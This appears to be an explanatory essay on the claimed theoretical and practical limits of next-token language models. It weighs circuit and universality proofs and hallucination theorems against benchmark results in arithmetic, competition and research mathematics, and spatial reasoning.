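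The neuron gives each earlier value a weight that depends only on how far back it is. Suppose it calculates three gates of a circuit at steps 1, 2 and 3. The second and third gates each use the value from one step earlier, so both connections must have the same weight even if the circuit needs different ones. Magen and colleagues avoid this problem by spacing the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. For example, four gates could go at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, where the distances between pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The neuron writes zeros at the steps in between.

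This neuron needs about as many weights as the whole circuit could have. For a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, it has on the order of a million weights and takes on the order of a million steps. The results show that very simple steps are enough to carry out a general computation. Magen and colleagues say the results don't show any saving in parameters.

Their second result shows how learning depends on the training data. If the data include every intermediate value, a standard method can find suitable weights efficiently. They tested this with a network that classifies small photographs with 72.15 percent accuracy. After training on records of the network's internal values for 4,000 images, the single neuron reached 72.11 percent. But if the data contain only inputs and final answers, no efficient method can learn every such neuron, assuming that one-way functions exist. These are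 functions that are impractical to reverse, as the hashes in Yudkowsky's example are meant to be.

That limit applies to any efficient learner, not just to language models. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove it, but can sometimes make up for missing recorded steps because the model writes its own. This works only if some attempts succeed, so Xiaomi dropped tasks that its model failed every time. Even when the training text includes the right steps, a model can learn a shortcut instead, as happened with the star-shaped graphs.

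### Why universality proves little

A computer is universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. In January 2026, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans proved in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that existing language models are universal in this sense, and that some are universal before any training.

Lewandowski and colleagues started from a universal Turing machine and translated it into 1,857 rules, nearly all of which replace two symbols with one. A model that follows every rule correctly can run any program if it repeatedly reads from the front of a string of symbols and adds its output to the end. The researchers used an automated search to find a prompt that made Meta's Llama 4 get all 1,857 rules right. They had the model always choose its most likely token, so checking each rule once was enough for a proof.

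They then did the same with untrained networks, whose parameters were still random. They trained only a codebook, which translated the symbols into inputs for the network and translated its outputs back. Once a network was above a certain size, they could find a codebook that made it follow all the rules. The codebook helps, but it translates the input one symbol at a time, so the random network still has to respond correctly to each pair.

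An untrained language model produces gibberish when asked a question. If it is already universal, then universality can't explain how it differs from a model that writes software or proves theorems. Similarly, a 1980s home computer given unlimited memory could run any modern program, but only after somebody had written it. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that training makes the difference. In their view, training makes a model easier to program, so a person can get the right computation by asking in ordinary language.

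They go too far when they conclude that the failures other researchers have reported show only that nobody has found the right prompt, and can't come from inherent computational limits. Their proof guarantees that some prompt exists for anything computable. For a hard problem, though, that prompt may have to contain the whole method, so whoever wrote it did the difficult part. The proof also depends on a string of unlimited length and an outer program that moves the model along it. Most people who say that a model can't reason mean that it won't find the method itself, and universality doesn't show that it will.

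### Limits that also apply to other programs

Some theorems do identify things that no next-token predictor can do, even with a chain of thought. One concerns text that must meet a condition. Suppose a model starts a phrase with "not" or "very" equally often. After "not", it writes "bad" 90 percent of the time and "good" 10 percent, and after "very" it always writes "good". "Not good" therefore makes up 5 percent of the output and "very good" 50 percent. Removing every phrase that contains "bad", while keeping the others in proportion, should raise those shares to about 9 and 91 percent. A program that only blocked the word "bad" would write each phrase half the time. To get the shares right, it must take into account, when choosing the first word, how likely each beginning is to lead to an allowed phrase.

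It can be extremely hard to know whether a partial text can be completed correctly. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) build on earlier work by Lin and colleagues. They consider a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that keeps only the texts whose solution is correct. A predictor that matched the filtered texts exactly would never write a puzzle that had no solution, so checking whether it could write a given puzzle would reveal whether the puzzle was solvable. If P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, no predictor that spends only polynomial time on each token can match the filtered texts exactly for all puzzles.

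Any other program or person that had to write such texts from left to right, with exactly the right probabilities and in polynomial time, would face the same limit. Puzzle-setters avoid it by choosing the solution first and building the puzzle around it. A program can also write complete texts and discard those that fail the check, which gives exactly the right probabilities but may take very many attempts. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by training a model to approximate the filtered texts, then discarding its failures. Their theorem rules out a perfect match but not a good approximation.

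According to other theorems, language models must sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods as fact. One argument numbers all possible question-answering programs and all questions, then defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than program 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than program 2's answer, and so on. Every program therefore gets at least one question wrong. The argument is valid, but it applies to any possible program, and to any person whose answers follow a fixed procedure. It also doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong, or how many.

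A more informative argument is about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the training text doesn't give a person's birthday, a base model can do no better than spread its probability over the calendar. It will usually complete "She was born on" with a date, because a date normally comes next, and the date will be wrong about 364 times in 365. A person who had to name a date would do equally badly, but people can say they don't know. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models can do this too, so hallucination isn't inevitable. They blamed it partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, guessing a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average. If a wrong answer scores minus one, guessing loses 0.99 points on average, and a model trained on such scores would learn to abstain.

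Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case of them, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing invented his theoretical machine to show that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Mathematicians don't have a general method either. They prove some statements and get stuck on others, and Turing's result doesn't prevent a language model from doing the same. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine could establish. Most logicians reject their argument, and if it were right, it would apply to every computer program, not just next-token predictors.

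## Predictions and results in arithmetic and mathematics

Mathematics is a good field for testing claims about limits because answers can usually be checked. Majumdar's reliability ceiling gives no reason to expect a barrier in mathematics, but researchers have predicted barriers there, first in simple addition and later in competition problems.

### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, which tells the story of the octopus, also has an appendix on arithmetic. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue the text five times. Four continuations gave the numbers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into dialogue and gave no answer. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

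The claim is very broad, though "We would argue" softens it a little. The paper defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, so "any pure LM" covers base models of every size. The paper's reason was that the answer depends on connecting the words to something outside language, in this case arithmetic.

Five continuations are weak evidence even about GPT-2. If the model had given "eight" a probability of one third, it would still have missed five times in a row about 13 percent of the time. The prompt also wasn't clearly a question, and a base model continues whatever kind of text it seems to have been given. In the essay *Imitating Imitation*, GPT-2 was asked how many feet fit in a shoe and often produced a story or a blog post. When the prompt began with "Question:" and ended with "Answer:", it replied "One" and attributed the answer to the journalist H.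 L. Mencken.

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference that July. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and no training beyond the next-token objective, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. OpenAI tested it on 2,000 random problems of each kind. In one version of the test, the prompt contained only the problem, and in another it also contained some solved examples. The scores below come from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) and are rounded to whole percentages.

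| Task | Problem only | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 77% | 100% |
| Subtracting two-digit numbers | 58% | 99% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34% | 80% |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 48% | 94% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4% | 26% |
| Subtracting four-digit numbers | 8% | 27% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 1% | 9% |
| Subtracting five-digit numbers | 1% | 10% |
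| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 20% | 29% |

The OpenAI team checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched its training data for the three-digit problems in the test and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it may have missed some. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and GPT-3's errors often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than a failure to recall an answer. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit sums right, and less than 10 percent on everything harder.

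Base models have since become almost perfect at simple sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four of them, with no instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 got every addition and subtraction right, and the other two, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, scored between 98.5 and 99.5 percent. Bender and Koller's prediction is false as a claim about what a pure language model can do.

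They could still defend a claim about meaning. Elsewhere in the paper they accept that code on the web includes tests, which pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner could get at the meaning of code through them. A sum printed with its answer is the same kind of pair. But they add that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise such tests, and nobody equipped these base models to recognise sums. Guerzhoy thinks the prediction failed because it didn't account for a network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Many rules fit any finite list of sums, and a network that favours simpler rules may arrive at addition.

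### Why addition was hard

In 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti argued that GPT-3 worked by statistical patterns, because it solved x + 4 = 10 correctly but answered 50000 to x + 40000 = 100000. They dismissed the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of general artificial intelligence as "uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to them, objects that they picked numbers of a size that OpenAI had already reported as a weakness, and ignored the three-digit sums that GPT-3 could do and smaller models couldn't. Floridi and Chiriatti's example does show that GPT-3 had no general method for addition, but it doesn't explain why, and two of the causes turned out to be fixable.

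One cause of arithmetic errors was the way the software split numbers into tokens. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) explains that it might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2". The model then has to learn that a token can stand for one digit or two, and that the same token can stand for units in one number and hundreds in another. Models also did better on numbers that were common in their training text, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). GPT-3 could solve some long sums that people often write, such as 12345678 + 87654321, but failed on most others of that length.

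Nogueira and colleagues measured how much the notation for numbers affected a model's arithmetic. They trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, on sets of 1,000 addition problems. With numbers in their usual form, it scored zero on sums of five digits or more. With a space between the digits, which made each digit its own token, it did much better but fell to zero by 15 digits. When they labelled every digit with its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", the model was almost perfect at 15 digits. In other experiments it learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits with this notation. The notation mainly affected how much data the model needed, since with enough examples it scored at least 97 percent in every notation they tried.

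The other cause was carrying. The sum of 48,765 and 51,234 is 99,999. Adding one to the second number makes the sum 100,000, which changes every digit of the answer. A model that writes from left to right has to choose the first digit before it has written out any carries, so it must work them all out in a single pass through its layers. The circuit theorems don't rule this out, since even multiplication is possible in one pass, but the model has to learn how during training.

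People avoid the problem by starting with the units. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on the next-token objective learned addition more accurately, and from fewer examples, when they wrote the answer backwards, because each digit then depends only on one column and one carry. Reversing the answer helped with the star-shaped graphs for a similar reason. The researchers still concluded that their arithmetic models had not learned the operations in full generality.

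GPT-2 can learn to add if every number is broken into its digits. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) trained it further on sums written this way, and it reached high accuracy on the four- and five-digit problems that the much larger GPT-3 had failed. The paper concluded that transformers could reason well enough for addition and subtraction, but that multiplication needed "a higher level of reasoning". The same year, Malach's simple network learned four-digit multiplication from worked examples.

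### Longer numbers than the training examples

Nogueira and colleagues found that even with better notation, their models failed on numbers longer than those in their training examples. They wrote that models "cannot seem to learn addition rules that are independent of the length", and that using larger models, more computation or more data didn't appear to help. They based this on experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and worded it as an observation, not a proof.

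Within a year, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues reported progress on it in *Show Your Work* (2021). They thought having to answer in one pass made long sums hard for models, so they trained models to write their working in a "scratchpad" first. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then the answer, 86. At each step, the model can read the carry from the scratchpad instead of keeping track of it internally.

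For the 2021 paper "Show Your Work", researchers trained models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. The models without a scratchpad, in which to write down their working, failed completely on the longer sums. Among the models with one, larger models did better. This partly contradicts the doubt that size would help, but the test sums were only one or two digits longer than the longest training sums.

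*Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) trained models on 1,000 sums of one to five digits and tested them on sums of up to 30 digits. One model, DeBERTa, was almost perfect on the lengths it had trained on but got every longer sum wrong, even when it wrote out detailed steps. With a different method, in which a "tutor" demonstrated every small action for the model to copy, the model scored 100 percent at every length tested. Goldstein's team later got a transformer to do 100-digit sums by giving it extra information about each digit's position.

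Nogueira and colleagues were therefore right that scale alone wouldn't fix the standard recipe, at least in the cases researchers tested. The solutions came from changes to the working, the training examples or the way the network represents positions, the last of which Nogueira and colleagues had suggested improving. Their result accurately describes a fault in one design, but that fault isn't a limit on transformers in general.

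### Chain of thought

Nye and colleagues trained their models to use a scratchpad. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that very large models could write useful steps without further training when the prompt contained eight solved problems with their reasoning, followed by a new problem. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. With only answers in the examples, a model replied that 27 apples were left. With reasoning in the examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

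On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, this method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the improvement. A model might benefit just from producing more tokens before it answers, so they had it write a row of dots instead of reasoning. That gave about the same score as answering immediately. Writing the reasoning after the answer also gave about the same score, so the steps weren't just prompting the model to use relevant facts. The result with dots fits the theory of chain of thought described earlier, because a row of dots contains no intermediate results for later passes to use.

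Wei and colleagues then read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer. The reasoning was correct in 48, and the model had reached the other two answers by coincidence. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46 percent were nearly right, with a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. These results are evidence about the next-token objective because changing the prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. PaLM had learned to write such steps by predicting text, and researchers had missed the ability in earlier tests because they prompted the model to answer straight away.

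### The MATH forecasts

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 competition problems, which are much harder than simple arithmetic. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and probability at five levels of difficulty, and each has a full solution. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an easy example, which is to find the number of ways to choose n objects from n (the answer is 1).

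The best model in 2021 got 6.9 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that bigger budgets and more parameters would be "impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning if scaling trends continue", and that progress would probably need new algorithms. They extended the trend they had measured and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent. They predicted a practical limit that depended on the trend continuing, not a limit in principle.

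Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, then asked professional forecasters how fast the scores would rise. In August 2021 their median forecast for the end of June 2022 was 12.7 percent, and they expected more than 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they were so optimistic. At the end of June 2022, Google researchers announced that their model Minerva had scored 50.3 percent, almost 38 percentage points above the forecast for that date and about what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

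Minerva was PaLM with more next-token training on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. It used no calculator, formal prover or reinforcement learning. Its 50.3 percent score came from generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. A single solution was right 33.6 percent of the time, still far above the forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that extra size alone would help very little. The ordinary PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored only 8.8 percent, while a version of Minerva with just 8 billion parameters scored 14.1 percent. But they underestimated how much a model could gain from better training text and from writing out its reasoning, neither of which needed a new objective or a new kind of network. *Language Model Behavior*, published in March 2023, still cites Hendrycks and colleagues for the statement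 that models like these get less than 10 percent on competition mathematics.

In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1 solved about 95 percent of a sample of 500 MATH problems. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long chain of thought. From then on, the highest scores in mathematics came from systems with this kind of training. Those scores are much weaker evidence than earlier scores about what the next-token objective can achieve alone.

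### Olympiads and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year for the world's best school students, so a model can't have seen them in training. Each problem is worth 7 points, and contestants must write full proofs. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal. One was AlphaProof, the theorem prover that Zahavy worked on, and the other was a system for geometry. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days.

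A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal, with models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Both companies used reinforcement learning and no formal prover. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs at the company's request, so its result had less independent support when it was announced. Each system solved five problems and failed the sixth, and several students scored higher.

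FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has harder questions. Mathematicians wrote the questions in its top level, Tier 4, to resemble research problems but have definite answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

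The two scores come from different versions of the test. Tier 4 had 50 problems at first, and Epoch AI cut it to 43 in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The errors may have held down the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if they had made 42 percent of the Tier 4 answers impossible to match, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent, far above the early score of 5 percent. OpenAI paid for the problems and has access to many of the solutions, which is a reason for caution in comparing its models with other companies' models.

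A benchmark answer that a program can check is easier to produce than a proof. A model can sometimes find the right number by spotting a pattern or making a plausible guess, without being able to prove it. A high score on FrontierMath is therefore strong evidence of mathematical skill, but it doesn't show that a model can prove new theorems.

### Open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions. His site had marked the problems as open only because he didn't know of a paper that solved them. Searching the literature well is useful, but it is a different ability from proving something new, and for a few days people outside the company had mistaken the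 search results for new proofs.

A better-supported case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, solved Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less on its own, after some feedback on an earlier attempt, and that the result wasn't in the literature as far as anyone knew. Lean checked the proof, but people still had to decide which version of the problem Erdős had intended, because his wording allowed a trivial answer.

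The largest claim so far is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while the total energy of the fluid stays finite.

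International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents, copies of an unreleased model working together, spend about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. Over 88 hours, those agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or some 13 million each. Another model took 17 hours to turn the result into a Lean proof. LeCun's compounding-error formula implies that text as long as the agents wrote would contain mistakes at any realistic error rate, but a search like this can tolerate them because the agents can abandon failed attempts and only the final proof has to be right.

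The first reports differed on whether to treat the Navier-Stokes problem as solved. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that OpenAI had announced the result on a call with reporters, while the mathematicians it was in dispute with had published formal proofs. OpenAI's page, dated the same day, links to a written proof and a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it.

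By 22 September, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Lean version greatly reduces what people have to check. If the formal statement matches the prize problem and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, a successful check means the theorem is true, however the agents found it. Someone still has to confirm that the statement and its definitions correctly express the prize problem.

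The dispute was about credit. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem about the Euler equations with an added outside force. OpenAI said it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that they had solved a related problem, and that it recognised their priority on the one they had in fact solved. Rumours also circulated among mathematicians about where OpenAI's proof had come from. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the company denied all the allegations. These questions affect how much of the idea came from the agents, but not whether the proof is correct.

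Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. So the result shows that the system could finish a problem people were close to solving, but it is weaker evidence that the system could solve one people had no idea how to approach. It also doesn't count against Zahavy, who doubted only that language models could invent the assumptions of a new theory, because mathematicians had stated this problem precisely long before OpenAI's agents began.

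Mathematicians wanted to learn from the proof as well as know that it was correct. The written proof is 166 pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Buckmaster had hoped that work on the problem would produce new tools for understanding complicated flows, but no one has yet found any in the proof.

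On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says those without one could contain errors, so they remain the company's claims until mathematicians have checked them line by line.

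## Predictions and results in spatial reasoning and physics

Because LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and code, his main prediction now depends on how well language models deal with the physical world. People use phrases such as "physical reasoning" for several abilities: answering everyday questions about what objects do, solving puzzles about shapes and positions, doing physics as a scientist does, and controlling a robot. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) puts predicting how objects move and acting on them into a single category, "embodied reasoning". But models have improved at very different speeds in these abilities, so success at one is weak evidence about the others.

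### The object on the table

In January 2022, LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something he thought no text-trained model would ever learn. If someone pushes a table with an object on it, the object moves too. LeCun said of "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is" that "it's never gonna learn about this". "That information is just not present in any text," he said. Fridman suggested that people could write down ten million such facts to give a machine a head start. LeCun had already called that approach basically hopeless, citing a project that had tried it for 30 years.

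He was wrong about the text, because mechanics textbooks have a standard exercise about a block resting on a moving platform. The block moves with the platform as long as the platform's acceleration stays below μg, where μ measures the friction between them and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.3, the limit is about 2.9 metres per second squared. A sharper jerk leaves the block behind, which is how the tablecloth trick works. Even without textbooks, a model could infer the usual outcome from stories about waiters carrying trays or cups sliding off tables on ships.

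Text-only models had already learned a lot of practical physics by then. In PIQA, a test from 2019, a model chooses between two ways of doing an everyday task. One question is how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it, so that suction lifts the yolk, and the wrong answer is to keep pushing. People get about 95 percent of the questions right. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got 81 percent right without seeing any solved examples. Someone who knew 62 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score on average. OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have been in GPT-3's training data.

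In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that, a year after the interview, GPT-4 could easily reason about physical interactions like the one in LeCun's example. But GPT-4 could take images as input, so its answers don't reliably show what a model can learn from text alone. Transcripts of the interview are also online, so any later model may have been trained on the example. GPT-3's score is therefore better evidence against LeCun's general claim than a later model's correct answer to his exact question.

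Models could still miss an everyday fact when a question included distracting details. In an example from Freethink, Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables left on top. The answer is zero, because they have fallen off. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, usually answered one or two. Two would be right if nothing had fallen and a tomato counted as a fruit, so the models may have treated the problem as one about classifying plants. On SimpleBench, a collection of about 200 trick questions of this kind, the best score rose from 42 percent in September 2024 to 76 percent in November 2025, compared with 84 percent for a small group of people.

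### Gears, cubes and rotated boards

Spatial puzzles are harder for language models because they require keeping track of how several positions relate to one another, as well as knowing the relevant facts. Trencseni (2023) recalls in *Testing GPT-4 spatial reasoning and comprehension* that GPT-3 failed every question he asked about people standing in a square room. In one such room, four people stand in the corners and Ed stands in the centre, looking at Alice in the north-west corner. To tell who is behind Ed, a model has to find the opposite corner and remember who is there.

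In March 2023, LeCun posed a puzzle about seven gears in a circle, each meshing with the gears on either side. If someone turns gear 3 clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn? Meshing gears turn in opposite directions, so going one way round the circle gives

gear 3 clockwise → 4 anticlockwise → 5 clockwise → 6 anticlockwise → 7 clockwise

and going the other way gives

gear 3 clockwise → 2 anticlockwise → 1 clockwise → 7 anticlockwise

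Gear 7 can't do both, so none of the gears can turn. The same happens in any ring with an odd number of gears, while a ring of six would turn freely. The puzzle is hard because someone who follows the gears in only one direction gets an answer that seems right.

GPT-4 got the gear question wrong at first. Users then reported a correct answer after they told it to think step by step and added that the question came from Yann LeCun, who doubted the power of AIs like it. The added text didn't explain how gears work, so GPT-4 must already have had the knowledge it needed. The instruction to think step by step probably helped most, since it gave the model room to trace both directions, but we can't separate its effect from that of LeCun's name, or from luck, using a few online posts. GPT-4 also correctly answered many of the prompts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to show earlier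 models failing, according to *gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs* (2023).

AGI Friday gives a simpler example. An old Llama model from Meta was asked how many faces each half of a cube has after the cube is cut in two, and it answered three. Three is half of the cube's six faces, but no flat cut through the middle leaves halves with three faces. A cut parallel to a face leaves two blocks with six faces each, and other cuts can give five or seven. Reeves writes that a modern model gets this right.

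GPT-5 still had trouble with a rotated noughts-and-crosses board in August 2025, Futurism reported. It correctly wrote that turning the board by 90 degrees leaves the game the same, but added that players might misjudge their moves on the rotated board. An empty three-by-three grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so the rotation wouldn't confuse them. A commenter on *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025) took this to show that such models are still very bad at spatial reasoning, while another noted that there were many GPT-5 models. A single chat therefore doesn't show what the strongest one could do.

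### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests allow a more systematic comparison. The researcher François Chollet designed the first in 2019 to measure how well a system works out an unfamiliar rule. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change, and the system has to apply the same change to a new grid. In an example from *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), every shape is a square with one cell missing, and the answer fills in the missing cells.

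Most people can recognise a shape in a grid at a glance. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers, one after another. In a grid 20 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 20 numbers apart in the text, so the model has to reconstruct the columns before it can recognise the shape.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. The system has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. Its score also depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported these scores:

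| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best models at launch | Under 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
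| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The two Astra scores come from the same model on the same day. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so the 62.7 percent score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's record of earlier moves. Astra scored 99.9 percent with this better-suited software, which shows that much of the remaining difficulty under the Standard harness came from how the system handled a long game.

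A commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* argued that AI companies give a well-known test special attention and train their models for it, so scores rise more than general ability does. The table gives this some support, because scores fell with each new version of the test. OpenAI had also trained o3 on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The essayist replied that the third version requires new skills, such as playing a game, and that models learn whole categories of problem instead of individual puzzles.

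The speed of the recovery supports the essayist's argument. Models took five years to master ARC-AGI-1. The essay, published in July 2026, listed spatial reasoning among the biggest gaps between models and people, and cited a score under 10 percent on ARC-AGI-3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra passed 60 percent within two months. Special training may explain part of that rise, but if companies can close each gap so quickly, the gaps are unlikely to be limits in principle.

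### Clocks, maps and rooms

Models do worse when they have to get the spatial information from a picture. ClockBench, a test from September 2025, uses photographs and drawings of clocks with hands. People read 89 percent of them correctly, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13 percent. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 puts the best model's accuracy at reading such clocks at 50.1 percent. Companies had by then announced gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad, so a model that is good at mathematics isn't necessarily good at reading clocks.

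Models also struggle with metro maps. *Can MLLMs Guide Me Home?* (2025) tested models on planning journeys with detailed transit maps of 30 cities. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, got more than a third of the questions wrong. The model has to follow a coloured line through bends and crossings, read the station names beside it, and identify where a passenger can change trains. An error in any of these steps can make the route wrong, even if the model can plan well from a correct list of stations.

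Familiar patterns from training can also override what is in the picture. In 2025, another group of researchers altered well-known images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count details such as the stripes. The models averaged 17 percent correct and mostly gave the number that fit the normal version. Critics of next-token prediction would expect such errors, since the models give the most common continuation instead of the answer the image supports.

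The benchmark VSI-Bench tests models on the layout of rooms, using videos that people filmed while walking through buildings. The questions include how far apart two pieces of furniture are and which way to turn to reach an object. In December 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 45 percent, while people scored 79 percent on a smaller sample. Newer models may score higher, as they did with clocks.

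Some of these failures come from misreading the image, and others from reasoning badly about it. *LLMs Struggle With Images; Users Struggle With Prompts* discusses a diagram of two triangles in which the free versions of Gemini and GPT had repeatedly misjudged one of the angles. It presents a conversation meant to show how a person's verbal guidance can help Claude get past such difficulties. If a model solves a geometry problem from a description but fails when given the diagram, the cause is probably a misreading of the image. Better training on images could fix that without replacing the next-token objective.

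### Physics as a science

LeCun's exception for symbols seems to cover much of physics. The benchmark CritPt, published in September 2025, tests whether models can do research-level physics. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 problems based on their own work, in fields such as astrophysics, quantum physics and fluid dynamics. Each problem is about the size of a small project for a beginning researcher, and the answers are hard to guess but easy for a program to check.

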